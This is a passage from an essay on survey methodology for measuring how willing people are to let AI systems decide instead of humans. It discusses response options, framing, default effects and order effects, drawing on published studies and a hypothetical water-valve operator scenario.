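| AI decides, and a human always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| Human decides, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Human decides without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The change differed greatly by region. The share who wanted only humans to decide on discontinuing a therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers, but from 28% to 32% among German speakers. The survey can't show that ChatGPT caused these increases. Baumann and colleagues found a large increase in Swiss news coverage of AI over the period and suggest that reports of errors and bias made people more sceptical, but they did not test this. This survey and the 35-country one predate the spread of agents that act for their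 users, so they are better evidence of how answers vary than of what people think in late 2026.

The two Swiss questions give very different impressions of the same respondents. In 2023, 31.5% of answers rated an AI decision as rather or definitely acceptable, but only 6.7% chose AI deciding alone. People can accept an arrangement without thinking it the best one. The acceptability question also does not specify whether anyone checks the decision, and many respondents probably assumed that someone would. Support is low elsewhere too when a question rules out human checks. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten US adults would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, lending and parole.

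When a survey includes a mixed option, it is often by far the most popular answer. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of a random sample of 1,397 US adults, conducted from 19 to 23 March. Interviewers asked whether, if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, people would prefer to rely solely on AI, solely on a human or on a combination of both. Of those asked, 81% chose the combination, 14% the human and 3% the AI.

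Options that combine human and AI judgement aren't always the most popular. *85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026) reports a study from *JMIR Formative Research* in which 62.8% of people most trusted a physician's expertise alone for a diagnosis. Another 26.7% preferred a doctor who then uses AI for a second opinion, and 7.8% preferred an AI diagnosis that a doctor reviews. That study specified whether the doctor or the AI went first, while Quinnipiac's respondents could imagine any division of labour they liked when they chose "combination". Quinnipiac also stipulated that the AI was better. Either difference could account for much of the gap between the two results.

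Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, studied what they call algority, the tendency to treat an algorithm's output as authoritative where one might otherwise defer to a human expert. They collected 610 complete questionnaires between November 2022 and January 2024, starting with computer science students in Milan and asking participants to pass the questionnaire on. For job interviews, criminal judgments and creditworthiness, respondents could favour a human, an AI or the two working together.

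In the criminal case, people who favoured collaboration differed reliably in their trust in automation from those who favoured human judgment, but the study found no reliable difference for job interviews or creditworthiness. Even in the criminal case, the arrangement people chose explained only about 2% of the variation in trust. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that people who favour collaboration are a distinct group, but very little reason to treat that choice as a sign of medium trust. Someone can trust a system a great deal and still favour collaboration because they want a judge to make the final decision.

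### Five readings of the Swiss answers

Baumann and colleagues merge the two middle arrangements into one category, human-AI collaboration, because they consider them conceptually very similar. They therefore report that most people favour collaboration, though fewer than before. Other groupings of the same answers are just as easy to defend.

| Grouping | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human and AI both take part (the merged category) | 72.1% | 66.7% |
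| AI takes some part | 80.0% | 73.4% |
| A human takes some part | 90.1% | 92.2% |
| AI makes the decision, checked or not | 37.9% | 32.7% |
| A human makes the decision, advised or not | 60.1% | 66.1% |

A newspaper could truthfully use the 2023 column to report either that three-quarters of the Swiss want AI involved in important decisions or that two-thirds want humans to make them.

Merging the two middle categories is the wrong choice for studying who cedes control. When AI decides under human supervision, its decision takes effect unless a person steps in, but when a human decides with AI advice, nothing happens until that person decides. The boundary on the Sheridan and Verplank scale between acting on human approval and acting unless vetoed runs between these two arrangements. The paper also reports the categories separately. The merged category shrank by 5.4 points, and 3.9 of those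 came from AI deciding under human supervision. Support for human decisions with AI advice fell by only 1.5 points, which is within the range of chance. The Swiss therefore became more reluctant to let AI decide even under supervision, while their support for using its advice barely changed. Hiring was an exception, with support for a supervised AI decision rising from 17.7% to 20.1%.

The Swiss data also suggest which preferences an answer like Quinnipiac's "combination" might include. In 2023, about three in five of the answers in the merged category had the human deciding and two in five had the AI deciding. Nobody knows whether Americans who want both a radiologist and an AI would split the same way. If Quinnipiac had removed the combination and everyone who chose it had picked a side, the share for AI alone could have been anywhere between 3% and 84%. We can't assume that they would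 divide like those who did take a side, who preferred the human by 14 to 3, because people who choose a combination have already shown that they differ from people who don't.

### Two options or more

This uncertainty is the best argument for forced choice. When the operator and the agent at the water utility disagree with thirty seconds left, the valve either shuts or stays open. "A combination of both" may describe how the control room normally works, but it doesn't determine whether the valve shuts. An item with two options makes respondents say which consideration matters more when they can't have everything, and for many of them that is new information. If 81% choose the combination, a designer still doesn't know whether to give the agent or the operator priority.

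A middle option also lets respondents who are tired, or who don't want to seem reckless or backward, answer without weighing the question. If enough of them choose it, the result looks like a broad consensus for shared control when it partly reflects a wish to move on. Leaving out the middle option prevents this, but people who would have chosen it carelessly may choose one of the two remaining options just as carelessly.

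One argument against forced choice is that some respondents have no opinion. When Quinnipiac's interviewers asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, they offered "don't know enough" as an answer, and 46% chose it. The share was 69% among people who said they knew hardly anything about AI and 27% among those who said they knew a great deal, as one would expect if the answer was picking up real ignorance. On the question about medical scans, which offered no such answer, only 3% declined to choose. The comparison is loose because the questions differ in subject. But if anything like 46% of respondents to the valve item have no view on water mains, a forced choice will turn their guesses into a percentage that looks the same as one based on considered answers.

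A choice between only yes and no also hides the conditions people attach to their answers. Quinnipiac asked people whether they would be willing to have a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning tasks and setting their schedule. Of those polled, 15% were willing and 80% were unwilling. Meyers describes a similar poll of readers of the newsletter Daily Tech Insider that also offered the answer "maybe", on the condition of human oversight and a right of appeal. Only 1.3% said yes outright, 13.4% chose the conditional answer and 85.4% said no. The readers volunteered, so their percentages don't represent the public. Still, the results are consistent with most of the "willing" respondents in the national poll having a condition they had no way to express.

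The better format depends on how the answers will be used. A utility deciding how to set up its agent should offer the intermediate arrangements, because it could adopt any of them. A researcher who wants to know what operators would do in the thirty seconds of a disagreement should offer two options, since the operators will have only two. It is a mistake to use one kind of answer for the other purpose, for example by citing a large majority for "let the agent's decision stand" as public support for removing the operator's veto.

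### Grades and certainty

A graded scale keeps information that is lost when respondents have only two options. In the Swiss acceptability ratings, for example, opposition to AI decisions rose modestly, from 47.3% to 52.1%, counting both negative answers together. The share answering "rather unacceptable" hardly changed, and the whole increase came from "not acceptable at all". This matters to anyone planning to introduce such a system, because people who reject it outright probably won't change their minds after seeing it work, while those who are mildly uneasy might.

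The answers that Wheeler and colleagues offered range from none of the task to all of it, so they measure how much work the AI does but leave unclear how much control the person keeps. A respondent could hand over "the entire amount" of a flight booking and still expect to approve the payment. "A moderate amount" could mean that the agent finds three flights and the person books one, or that the agent books one and the person has a day to cancel. The researchers asked people at either end of the scale for their reasons but not people in the middle, because a list of reasons for or against automation could have forced those people into a position they had not taken.

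The headline figure can depend on how analysts treat the middle answers. In that survey, 40.8% of all judgements were for "a lot" or "the entire amount". If analysts leave out the "moderate" answers, as they sometimes do to get a cleaner comparison, the figure rises to 55%.

Another approach is to keep the forced choice and then ask respondents how sure they are. Suppose 1,000 people answer the valve item, with 550 letting the agent's decision stand and 450 overriding it, and each rates their certainty from 0 to 10. If 200 of the first group and 300 of the second answer 8 or more, 60% of the people who are sure would override, although a majority of the whole sample would not. A reversal like this can happen whenever the smaller group holds its view more firmly. Reporting both percentages would show readers that support for the agent's decision is less firm than opposition to it. Researchers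 can also use the ratings to check whether changes of wording mainly move people who were already unsure.

A low rating still doesn't show why the respondent chose it. Someone who answers 3 may know nothing about valves, may be torn between a flooded street and a dry hospital, or may want a veto that the item didn't offer. Asking what would change their mind would distinguish these cases, but it would take more time and attention. Wheeler and colleagues already asked each respondent around 20 questions about each of nine tasks, in a session meant to last about thirty minutes, which leaves roughly ten seconds per question.

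## Experiments that change how the scenario is described

A few words in a scenario's description can change the results considerably. A framing effect is a change in answers that comes from describing the same choice differently, but it is often hard to tell whether two descriptions offer the same choice. Telling respondents that an agent is cheap gives them a fact about it, and calling it a "teammate" may also lead them to infer one, for example that colleagues have worked with it and found it reliable. If respondents who read different descriptions answer differently, they may be reacting to the wording itself or to what it led them to believe.

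### The decision-maker already in place

Bambauer and Risch, in *Worse Than Human?*, asked US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether a human or an algorithm should make a decision about them. Each of the 3,971 people whose answers they kept read one scenario, in which a coffee shop picked its customer of the month, a bank considered a loan, a clinical trial selected patients or a traffic court ruled on a fine. Each respondent started with a randomly assigned human or algorithm, read how the two compared on price, speed, error rate and access to private data, and could then keep that decision-maker or switch.

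Of the people who started with the algorithm, 62% ended with it, compared with 42% of those who started with the human. This 20-point gap hardly changed with the price or speed on offer.

| Situation | Chose the algorithm after starting with it | Chose the algorithm after starting with the human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm cheaper or paid more | 71% | 51% |
| Same price | 53% | 32% |
| Algorithm faster | 67% | 46% |
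| Same speed | 58% | 38% |

Bambauer and Risch call this anchoring, though psychologists more often use that term for the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. It is also a default effect, the tendency to keep whatever applies if one does nothing. In the traffic scenario, the court assigned cases at random, so respondents had no reason to take the assignment as a recommendation. This makes it one of the cleaner examples of people responding to the description alone. The size of the effect is less certain, because an attention check just before the choice reminded respondents which decision-maker they had been given. Nobody answered without a default, so the data can't show whether the assignment pulled people towards the algorithm, towards the human or both. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, a short summary of the study, Bambauer and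 Risch suggest a forced choice with no initial setting to reduce the influence of defaults.

The valve item is a forced choice, but its wording implies a default. "Let the agent's decision stand" describes doing nothing, and "override it" describes stepping in. If the item asked whether the operator approves or rejects the agent's decision, doing nothing would leave the valve open. An effect as large as the one in the table would move the result by 20 points. The first wording describes a veto and the second an approval requirement, so the item should use the one that matches the real system.

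Descriptions of price, speed and accuracy, by contrast, give respondents information that bears on the choice. When the algorithm was cheaper or paid more, 61% chose it, compared with 43% when it matched the human on price or payment. Accuracy seems to have had a much larger effect in Bambauer and Risch's data, where about a third of respondents chose the algorithm when its error rate was high and 66% when it was low. They nevertheless conclude that price mattered more, because some people accepted a worse algorithm for a better price. When the human had a low error rate and the algorithm a high one, 17% chose the algorithm at equal prices and 34% when it was the better deal, so two-thirds still chose the more accurate human.

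Bambauer and Risch's headline figure, that 52.2% of all respondents chose the algorithm, also depends on the design. The algorithm always cost the same as the human or less, and was always at least as fast. When price and speed were equal, 38% chose the algorithm. If the human had been cheaper in some scenarios, they would presumably have reported that most people prefer humans.

### Compared with whom

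When an operator overrides an agent, it matters whose judgement replaces the agent's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 403 people to estimate how one US state ranked for airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Before estimating, participants chose whose estimate would determine the bonus. When the choice was between a statistical model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when the choice was between the same model and their own estimate. Both groups were about equally confident in the model, and the difference arose because people were more confident in their own estimate than in another participant's.

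The two groups faced different alternatives, so this is a change of facts, which is easy to make by accident. "You disagree with the agent" asks respondents to compare the agent's judgement with their own, while "the duty operator disagrees" asks them to compare it with a trained stranger's. Percentages from the two versions aren't comparable, even if everything about the agent is the same.

In other experiments, Logg and colleagues changed only the name of the source. They had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them an estimate of 163 pounds and let them revise. Some read that an algorithm had produced the estimate, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. They measured weight on advice, the change in a person's guess divided by the gap between the first guess and the advice. The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people,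 so someone who first guessed 143 pounds would revise to 152 with the algorithm's advice and 149 with the people's. Logg and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation, relying more on a machine than on people whose advice is just as good.

Although the advice was identical, the effect may not come from wording alone. "An algorithm" is less specific than "the average estimate of participants", so people may have imagined something more sophisticated than an average. The algorithm was an average, but relying on it would have been reasonable given that mistaken belief.

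These participants saw one adviser each, a format called separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, people see the options side by side, which makes some features easier to judge. An error rate of 5%, for example, is hard to judge until one sees another of 10%. Preferences sometimes reverse between the two formats, so Logg and colleagues tried both with 154 students and other volunteers. People who saw one adviser again gave more weight to the algorithm (0.50) than to another participant (0.35). When a third group could choose between the two, 39 of 52 chose the algorithm. The preference held in both formats, but the two measures are too different to show in which format it was stronger.

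Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, used joint evaluation to put human and machine on equal terms. They argue that some studies finding algorithm aversion told participants little about the algorithm, or less than about the human. In their own scenarios, a table set out two offers, one from a human expert and one from an algorithm. Each offer included either a final say or none, and either a high or a low benefit. They ran three experiments, one with real money. The samples add up to 631 people, although the abstract gives 841.

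In the stock market scenario, 211 UK adults answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The average was 3.75, too close to the midpoint of 4 to count as a preference for either. With a promised return of 21% instead of 3% from the algorithm, the average rose from 2.57 to 4.97. When the investor kept the final say, it rose only from 3.49 to 3.99. In a dating scenario, 210 people slightly preferred the human, with an average of 3.5, and control mattered more. The average rose from 2.89 to 4.19 when the algorithm was 95% accurate instead of 75%, and from 2.66 to 4.36 when the user kept the final say.

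Schaap and Bosse conclude that people weigh control against benefits differently in different areas of life. That is plausible, but the comparison depends on how far apart the levels are, as it did in the German hospital survey. A return seven times as high is a much bigger step than 20 extra points of matchmaking accuracy. Comparing finance with romance would require benefits that people find equally attractive.

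The dating results seem to conflict with another experiment by Logg and colleagues, in which 286 people predicted how attractive a stranger would find a potential date. They gave more weight to advice from an algorithm (0.38) than to advice from 48 other people (0.26). The source of the human advice probably explains part of the difference, because Schaap and Bosse offered a human expert and Logg and colleagues offered ordinary people. The tasks also differed, since Schaap and Bosse's participants imagined their own date, while Logg and colleagues' participants predicted someone else's taste. Together, the two studies don't support a general claim that people prefer humans in romantic matters.

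### Tool, teammate or employee

Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, asked participants to imagine a working day in recruiting or science with an AI system. They presented the system to some participants as a tool and to others as a teammate. The two versions differed in how they described the cooperation as well as in what they called the AI.

The change made almost no difference to how participants saw the AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 65 people who read the teammate version rated it 2.68 as a teammate, and the 81 who read the tool version rated it 2.56. On a slider from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), the averages were 31 and 28. Most people apparently thought of it as a tool whatever the text called it. With groups of this size, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it doesn't rule out a small effect.

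Hoffmann and colleagues then compared people by how they themselves saw the AI. Those who saw it as more of a teammate reported more team cohesion, with a correlation of 0.80. This can't show that calling an AI a teammate increases cohesion, because the label didn't cause people to see it as one. The questions also overlap. One item for the teammate rating is "The AI and I together form a social unit", and one for cohesion is "I have a good relationship with the AI". Someone who agrees with the first will probably agree with the second.

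A label seems to have had a larger effect in a study led by Emma Wiles of Boston University. According to the magazine Success, managers checked the same work less thoroughly if they thought an AI "employee" had produced it than if they thought an AI tool had. Less careful review is more relevant to ceding control than a rating of team spirit is, because a manager who checks less lets more of the AI's decisions take effect. In Wiles's survey of 1,261 managers in HR and finance, 31% said they already present AI as a teammate.

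The two findings are compatible. A manager checking a document has to decide how much care to take, and the word "employee" might suggest that somebody else is responsible for mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues' participants had nothing to check. If the label does work this way, it gives managers a false belief about who is responsible.

Adjectives can change people's reactions to an AI, as nouns can. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four preregistered vignette experiments (they published their plans before collecting data) with 2,702 people. They described an AI as autonomous, as sentient, as both or as neither. On average, sentience changed people's reactions more than autonomy did. A researcher who gives the valve agent worries or feelings to make the scene livelier would therefore be changing an important fact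 about it, probably without meaning to.

### Gains in efficiency and loss of control

Most descriptions of an AI system mention either what it will achieve or what people will give up. For *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) ran a preregistered factorial survey in the United Kingdom on tax administration, welfare benefits and bail risk assessment. The vignettes described either a service run by people or one that used AI, and some of the AI versions stressed a drawback: nobody can understand how the system reaches its decisions, the government can no longer do without it, or citizens have no clear way to challenge it.

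When the description stressed gains in efficiency, trust in government rose but perceived control fell. When it stressed one of the drawbacks, both fell sharply in all three areas. As with the eye-doctor vignettes, measuring only trust would have missed part of the result.

These descriptions change the facts of the scenario as well as the wording. Learning that there is no way to appeal, for example, ought to matter to a citizen. The efficiency result is harder to interpret. Compared with a service run by people, the favourable version both introduces an AI system and promises better performance, and the sense of lost control may come entirely from the AI. To find out, a researcher would also need a version in which human officials become equally efficient.

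Wuttke and colleagues think their results point to a danger they call "failure by success", in which early gains lead governments to rely on AI until citizens notice what they have lost. The experiment supports one part of this, that people react badly when someone points out the risks. A survey taken at one time can't show whether people would notice the risks unprompted over years of using a service.

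### Penalties, rewards and permission to act

Bambauer and Risch report that people are more likely to want a human to decide as the stakes rise. The share choosing the algorithm was 56% for the coffee gift card, 58% for the bank loan, 50% for the clinical trial and 44% for the traffic fine. The loan doesn't fit this pattern, since it matters far more than the gift card but the difference between their shares could be due to chance.

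Valence, whether a decision brings something good or something bad, fits these figures at least as well. The gift card and the loan are both things the respondent hopes to get. The fine is a penalty, and it was the only scenario in which most people chose the human. In a pilot, Bambauer and Risch also included a criminal verdict and found no significant difference between it and the traffic fine, even though the verdict is a much more serious penalty. The clinical trial, which offers hope to someone who is ill, fell in between, so stakes and valence may both matter.

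A cleaner test would keep the stakes equal and change only whether the decision concerns a gain or a loss. In one version, an algorithm could decide whether respondents receive $250, and in the other, whether they must pay $250. Researchers could also ask whether an AI agent should choose which of two employees to promote or, in the other version, which to dismiss. A preference for humans in the dismissal version would not necessarily be a bias, because a person facing dismissal may want someone who can hear an explanation and be held responsible afterwards.

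Answers also change with how much the scenario lets the AI do on its own. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the personal values of 121 people in the US and UK and built three AI advisers for each of them. The advisers responded to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion that leaves less time for the children. One adviser recommended what the person's values favoured and gave reasons that matched those values. The second made the same recommendation for reasons that didn't match. The third gave reasons that matched but recommended the opposite.

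After eight dilemmas, participants most often chose to ask the adviser that shared their values but disagreed with them about what to do (40% of choices). They then considered new tasks in which they could consult an adviser, let it draft a message for them to review, or let it act on their behalf. They chose no adviser in 12% of choices about consulting and 38% of choices about letting the AI act. For the new tasks, their preferences also shifted towards the adviser that agreed with them about both values and what to do.

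Both changes make sense, because people can learn from an adviser that disagrees with them and still ignore its advice, but they have to live with a message that an AI sends for them. The 38% shouldn't be read as a general level of reluctance, though. Participants had just read 24 replies from these advisers, and a third of the replies recommended the course that went against the participant's own values. People who had seen only an adviser that agreed with them might have refused less often. Each participant also answered about all three roles, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

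### Reasoning or bias

One could object that many of these results don't show a problem with the method. Bambauer and Risch say that their respondents behaved much like the rational consumers of economic theory. A person who accepts a cheap, accurate algorithm and rejects an expensive, inaccurate one has used the information in the scenario, and a questionnaire that produced the same percentage for both would be useless. On this view, shifting answers don't discredit scenarios, but they do mean that a percentage should be quoted with the facts respondents were given.

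The objection holds for price, accuracy, the right of appeal and the power to act. It doesn't cover the randomly assigned decision-maker, which gave respondents no relevant information but still moved their answers by 20 points. Some descriptions fall between these cases because they state the same facts but suggest different ones. Here are two versions of the valve item.

> You are the duty operator at a water utility. An AI agent has decided to shut a main valve, and you disagree. The agent was right in 95 of its last 100 alarms. Do you let its decision stand or override it?

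> You are the duty operator at a water utility. An AI agent has decided to shut a main valve, and you disagree. The agent was wrong in 5 of its last 100 alarms. Do you let its decision stand or override it?

The two records are identical. Suppose that 64% of people let the decision stand in the first version and 52% in the second. One explanation is that the word "wrong" puts people off. Another is that they reasonably infer from the mention of errors that five is a lot for such an agent, since people tend to mention errors when there are more than they expected.

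To separate the explanations, the researcher can tell some respondents what they may otherwise try to infer. Half of the respondents for each version also read, "This record is typical for agents of this kind." The sentence rules out the inference without using the words "right" or "wrong". The invented figures below show what each explanation predicts.

| | "Right in 95" | "Wrong in 5" | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
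| Without the extra sentence | 64% | 52% | 12 points |
| With it, if people were drawing an inference | 63% | 61% | 2 points |
| With it, if people were reacting to the word | 64% | 52% | 12 points |

A result between the last two rows would mean that both contribute. The test needs a large sample because it compares one gap with another. With 1,000 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the change in the gap is about 6 points. A fall from 12 points to 2 would be clear, but a fall from 12 to 8 could be due to chance. Researchers can also ask respondents afterwards how good they think the agent is compared with others, but people may adjust that answer to justify their choice.

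An easier check is to show the same person both versions and ask whether they should get the same answer. People who say yes but had answered them differently have made a mistake by their own standards. People who defend the difference will usually name the fact they had inferred, so the researcher knows what to add to the scenario.

Bambauer and Risch's data contain something close to the first test. When the error rates were unknown and price and speed were equal, 65% of respondents chose the human. The share was 60% when respondents read that both error rates were low, and 64% when both were high. Equal error rates therefore hardly changed the preference, which should have disappeared if it came from assuming that algorithms make more mistakes. The Brookings summary suggests that people split about evenly once accuracy was equal, but that figure averages in scenarios where the algorithm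 was cheaper or faster, so it can't be compared with the 65%.

Assumptions about error rates therefore explain little of the preference for humans in that study. The rest may come simply from wanting a person to decide, or from another inference, such as that a judge would listen to a driver's account of the stop sign. Each sentence added to the scenario can rule out only an inference the researcher has thought of, so it is worth interviewing people about the scenario first.

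If managers check an "AI employee" less carefully because they assume somebody else answers for its mistakes, a sentence naming the manager as responsible should make them more careful. If they still check it less carefully after reading that sentence, the company will have to change the label.

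## Experiments on the order of options and scenarios

Two questionnaires with the same wording can produce different answers because one lists "override it" before "let it stand", or asks about the hospital before the warehouses. Three separate effects can cause these differences.

| Effect | What differs between respondents | Proposed causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option-order effect | the place of an answer in the list | settling for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one |
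| Position effect | how early or late a scenario comes in the series | learning at first, fatigue later |
| Carry-over effect | which scenarios they answered before this one | contrast with the earlier scenario, or a wish to be consistent with the earlier answer |

If every respondent reads the scenarios in the same order, researchers can't separate the effect of a scenario's content from the effect of its position. Suppose everyone reads a warehouse scenario first and a hospital scenario ninth, and fewer people let the agent's decision stand in the hospital scenario. They may be responding to the hospital setting, they may be tired, or they may be repeating an answer they gave a minute earlier.

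### The place of an answer in the list

Suppose 400 people answer the valve item on a screen, and a random half see "let it stand" above "override it". Of those 200 people, 116 (58%) choose to let it stand. The other 200 see the options in reverse order, and 92 of them (46%) choose to let it stand. A study that used only the first order would report that most people defer to the agent, although 54% override it when the order is reversed.

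The option's share averages 52% across the two orders, so listing it first adds 6 points and listing it second subtracts 6. The 12-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22 points. The 52% also has a margin of error of about 5 points, so even the balanced study doesn't show which answer has the majority.

The usual explanation is satisficing, which means accepting a good enough answer to save effort. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) uses this idea to predict opposite order effects for written and spoken questions. People who read a list think hardest about the early options, mostly by looking for reasons to choose them, and may stop there. People who hear a list have little time to think about the first option before the interviewer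 reads the next, so they think most about the last one. If that is right, the valve item may lean towards "let it stand" online and towards "override it" over the telephone, even with identical wording.

Krosnick and Alwin tested order effects with written options in the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of US adults. People received a card listing 13 qualities and named the three most desirable in a child. Two-thirds got the standard list and the rest got it in reverse. When good manners came first on the list, 26.4% of people chose it, compared with 10.1% when it came last. The share choosing honesty fell from 65.7% when it was third on the list to 48.4% when it was eleventh. The changes were mostly larger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, who presumably find it harder to weigh 13 options. The people with the standard list were somewhat better educated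 because the assignment wasn't fully random, but Krosnick and Alwin think this made the effect look smaller than it was.

Respondents have much less opportunity to take shortcuts when they choose between only two options. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, pooled 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys, averaging 853 people each. Interviewers read two options to half of the respondents in one order and to the rest in reverse. An option gained 2.19 percentage points on average when it came last. The shift towards the last option was statistically significant in 19.2% of the experiments, compared with 1.8% for a shift towards the first, which fits the theory for spoken questions. People with at least some college education shifted by 0.57 points, and less educated groups by between 2.6 and 2.9.

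By that standard, 12 points would be an extraordinarily large effect for a two-option item. If a real study of 400 people found an effect that large, luck would probably account for much of it, and a larger study would probably find less. Small effects are also very hard to detect, since a researcher needs about 9,800 people in each order for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point shift. A study with a few hundred respondents that finds no significant order effect has only ruled out a very large one.

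The Gallup figure may still be too low for questions about AI agents. Almost half of those experiments concerned elections, candidates or the scandals around President Clinton. Many people had already made up their minds on these subjects, but few have an opinion about who should control, for example, a water main.

### How late a scenario comes

By the ninth valve scenario, respondents have had practice but may also be tired of the task. *First equals most important?* (Auspurg and Jäckle, 2012), a working paper that became a journal article in 2017, reviews earlier research on factorial surveys that found both effects. Over roughly the first ten vignettes, people judged faster and more consistently. After the tenth, they became less consistent, especially if they had less education. They also seemed to consider many features at first and only a few striking ones later. In the valve questionnaire,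 the hospital might therefore affect answers more in the ninth scenario than in the first, and the agent's track record less.

Long questionnaires seem to make people more sensitive to the order of options. In the Gallup surveys, each earlier question added about 0.03 points to the shift towards the last option, or 1.5 points after 50 questions. Holbrook and colleagues found no such trend in experiments that came after 20 or fewer questions. A set of nine valve scenarios with one question each should be short enough to avoid this effect, provided it doesn't come at the end of a long survey about something else.

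In *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments*, Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz (2020) showed some respondents vignettes in random order and others the most extreme cases first. Starting with the extremes shows people the whole range before they settle on how to use the answer scale. The two orders produced similar results across 7,895 ratings, and Sauer and colleagues recommend random order. This suggests that the choice between these orders has little effect on the overall results of a factorial survey. It doesn't rule out a strong influence of one particular scenario on another, because random order spreads such influences thinly over the whole set.

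The order of the details inside a scenario can also matter. Auspurg and Jäckle had 282 students rate how fair the pay of 20 imaginary employees was, with each employee's characteristics listed in a table in one of two orders. The order made no detectable difference when the table had eight characteristics and the students answered one question about each employee. It did make a difference with twelve characteristics. For example, work experience ranked fifth in importance in one order and eleventh in the other. Order also mattered with eight characteristics when the students answered a second question about each employee, though that result barely reached statistical significance.

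In the same paper, Auspurg and Jäckle used the students' ratings to calculate how much more a man should earn than an equally qualified woman for both salaries to seem equally fair. The difference was 341 euros a month in one order and 35 in the other, and they conclude that order effects can have large practical implications. This is one of the paper's weakest results, because the employee's sex had no statistically significant effect on the ratings in either order, and the difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). The result for work experience is better evidence of an order effect. The valve vignette has five features, so the order of its sentences probably matters little unless the researcher adds many more.

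### When one answer shapes the next

A respondent reads that an AI agent's decision to shut a valve would cut off water to a hospital, and she overrides it. The next scenario is identical except that some warehouses lose water instead. A contrast effect would make the warehouses seem trivial after the hospital, so she would be more willing to let the agent's decision stand. But if she wants to be consistent, she will override it again, because she has just taken the position that software shouldn't cut off water against an operator's wishes. These effects work in opposite directions and could cancel out in a large sample.

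The best evidence on order effects comes from moral dilemmas, especially the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill several people. In the switch version, someone can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the push version, someone can stop it only by pushing a bystander into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the bystander.

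Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people several dilemmas in one order or its reverse. Order changed the pattern of answers when all the dilemmas were of one kind, but had no major effect in two more varied series. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalyzed these data one dilemma at a time. Even in one of the varied series, average agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 when that dilemma came first and 1.5 when it came last, on a scale from −5 to +5. Average agreement in the other two dilemmas in that series hardly changed.

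Wiegmann and colleagues ran an experiment with five trolley scenarios, each only slightly different from the next. Half of the 50 participants started with the switch and ended with the push, and the other half saw the scenarios in reverse order. Of the 25 people who saw the switch first, 8 disagreed with diverting the trolley, compared with 17 of the 25 who saw it last. The average rating of the push was 2.16 out of 6 in both orders.

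So disapproval carried over to later scenarios and approval did not. A contrast effect can't explain this, because it would make diverting a trolley look better to someone who has just considered pushing a man to his death. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel a need to justify forbidding something, so someone who rejects the push thinks of a rule, such as never killing an innocent person, and then applies it to the switch too. Someone who approves of the switch needs no rule, so there is none to carry forward. The researchers also suggest that the push arouses stronger emotions, and say that their data can't distinguish between the two explanations. The sample is small, but the order effect runs in the same direction as in the older studies they review.

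If answers about AI agents follow the same pattern, seeing the hospital scenario first will make people stricter about the warehouses, but seeing the warehouses first will do little to make them more lenient about the hospital. Adding one alarming scenario to a questionnaire could then lower the measured willingness to cede control in every scenario after it. Wiegmann and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest between very similar scenarios, so it is a particular concern for questionnaires that repeat a scene with the human and the AI swapped.

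Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected two comparison groups. They then looked for conditions that would protect philosophers from this effect in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), a study of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated diverting the trolley at 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed a scenario like the push. Ratings of the push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. The share of participants who rated the push and the switch the same was 24% when the switch came first and 45% when the push came first.

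Order affected philosophers at least as much as the other participants, including philosophers who said they were experts on the trolley problem or already had a stable opinion about it. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two scenarios alike in one order and 56% in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half of the participants to reflect, to imagine other versions of each case and to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long, but order affected them just as much. A guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, reports that later work has confirmed the finding.

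In 2012, the order of the scenarios also changed how many philosophers endorsed the principle that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing them as a side effect. Endorsement was 62% after one order and 46% after the other. This result did not replicate in 2015, when the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Order reliably changes judgements of particular cases, but it may or may not change people's general views.

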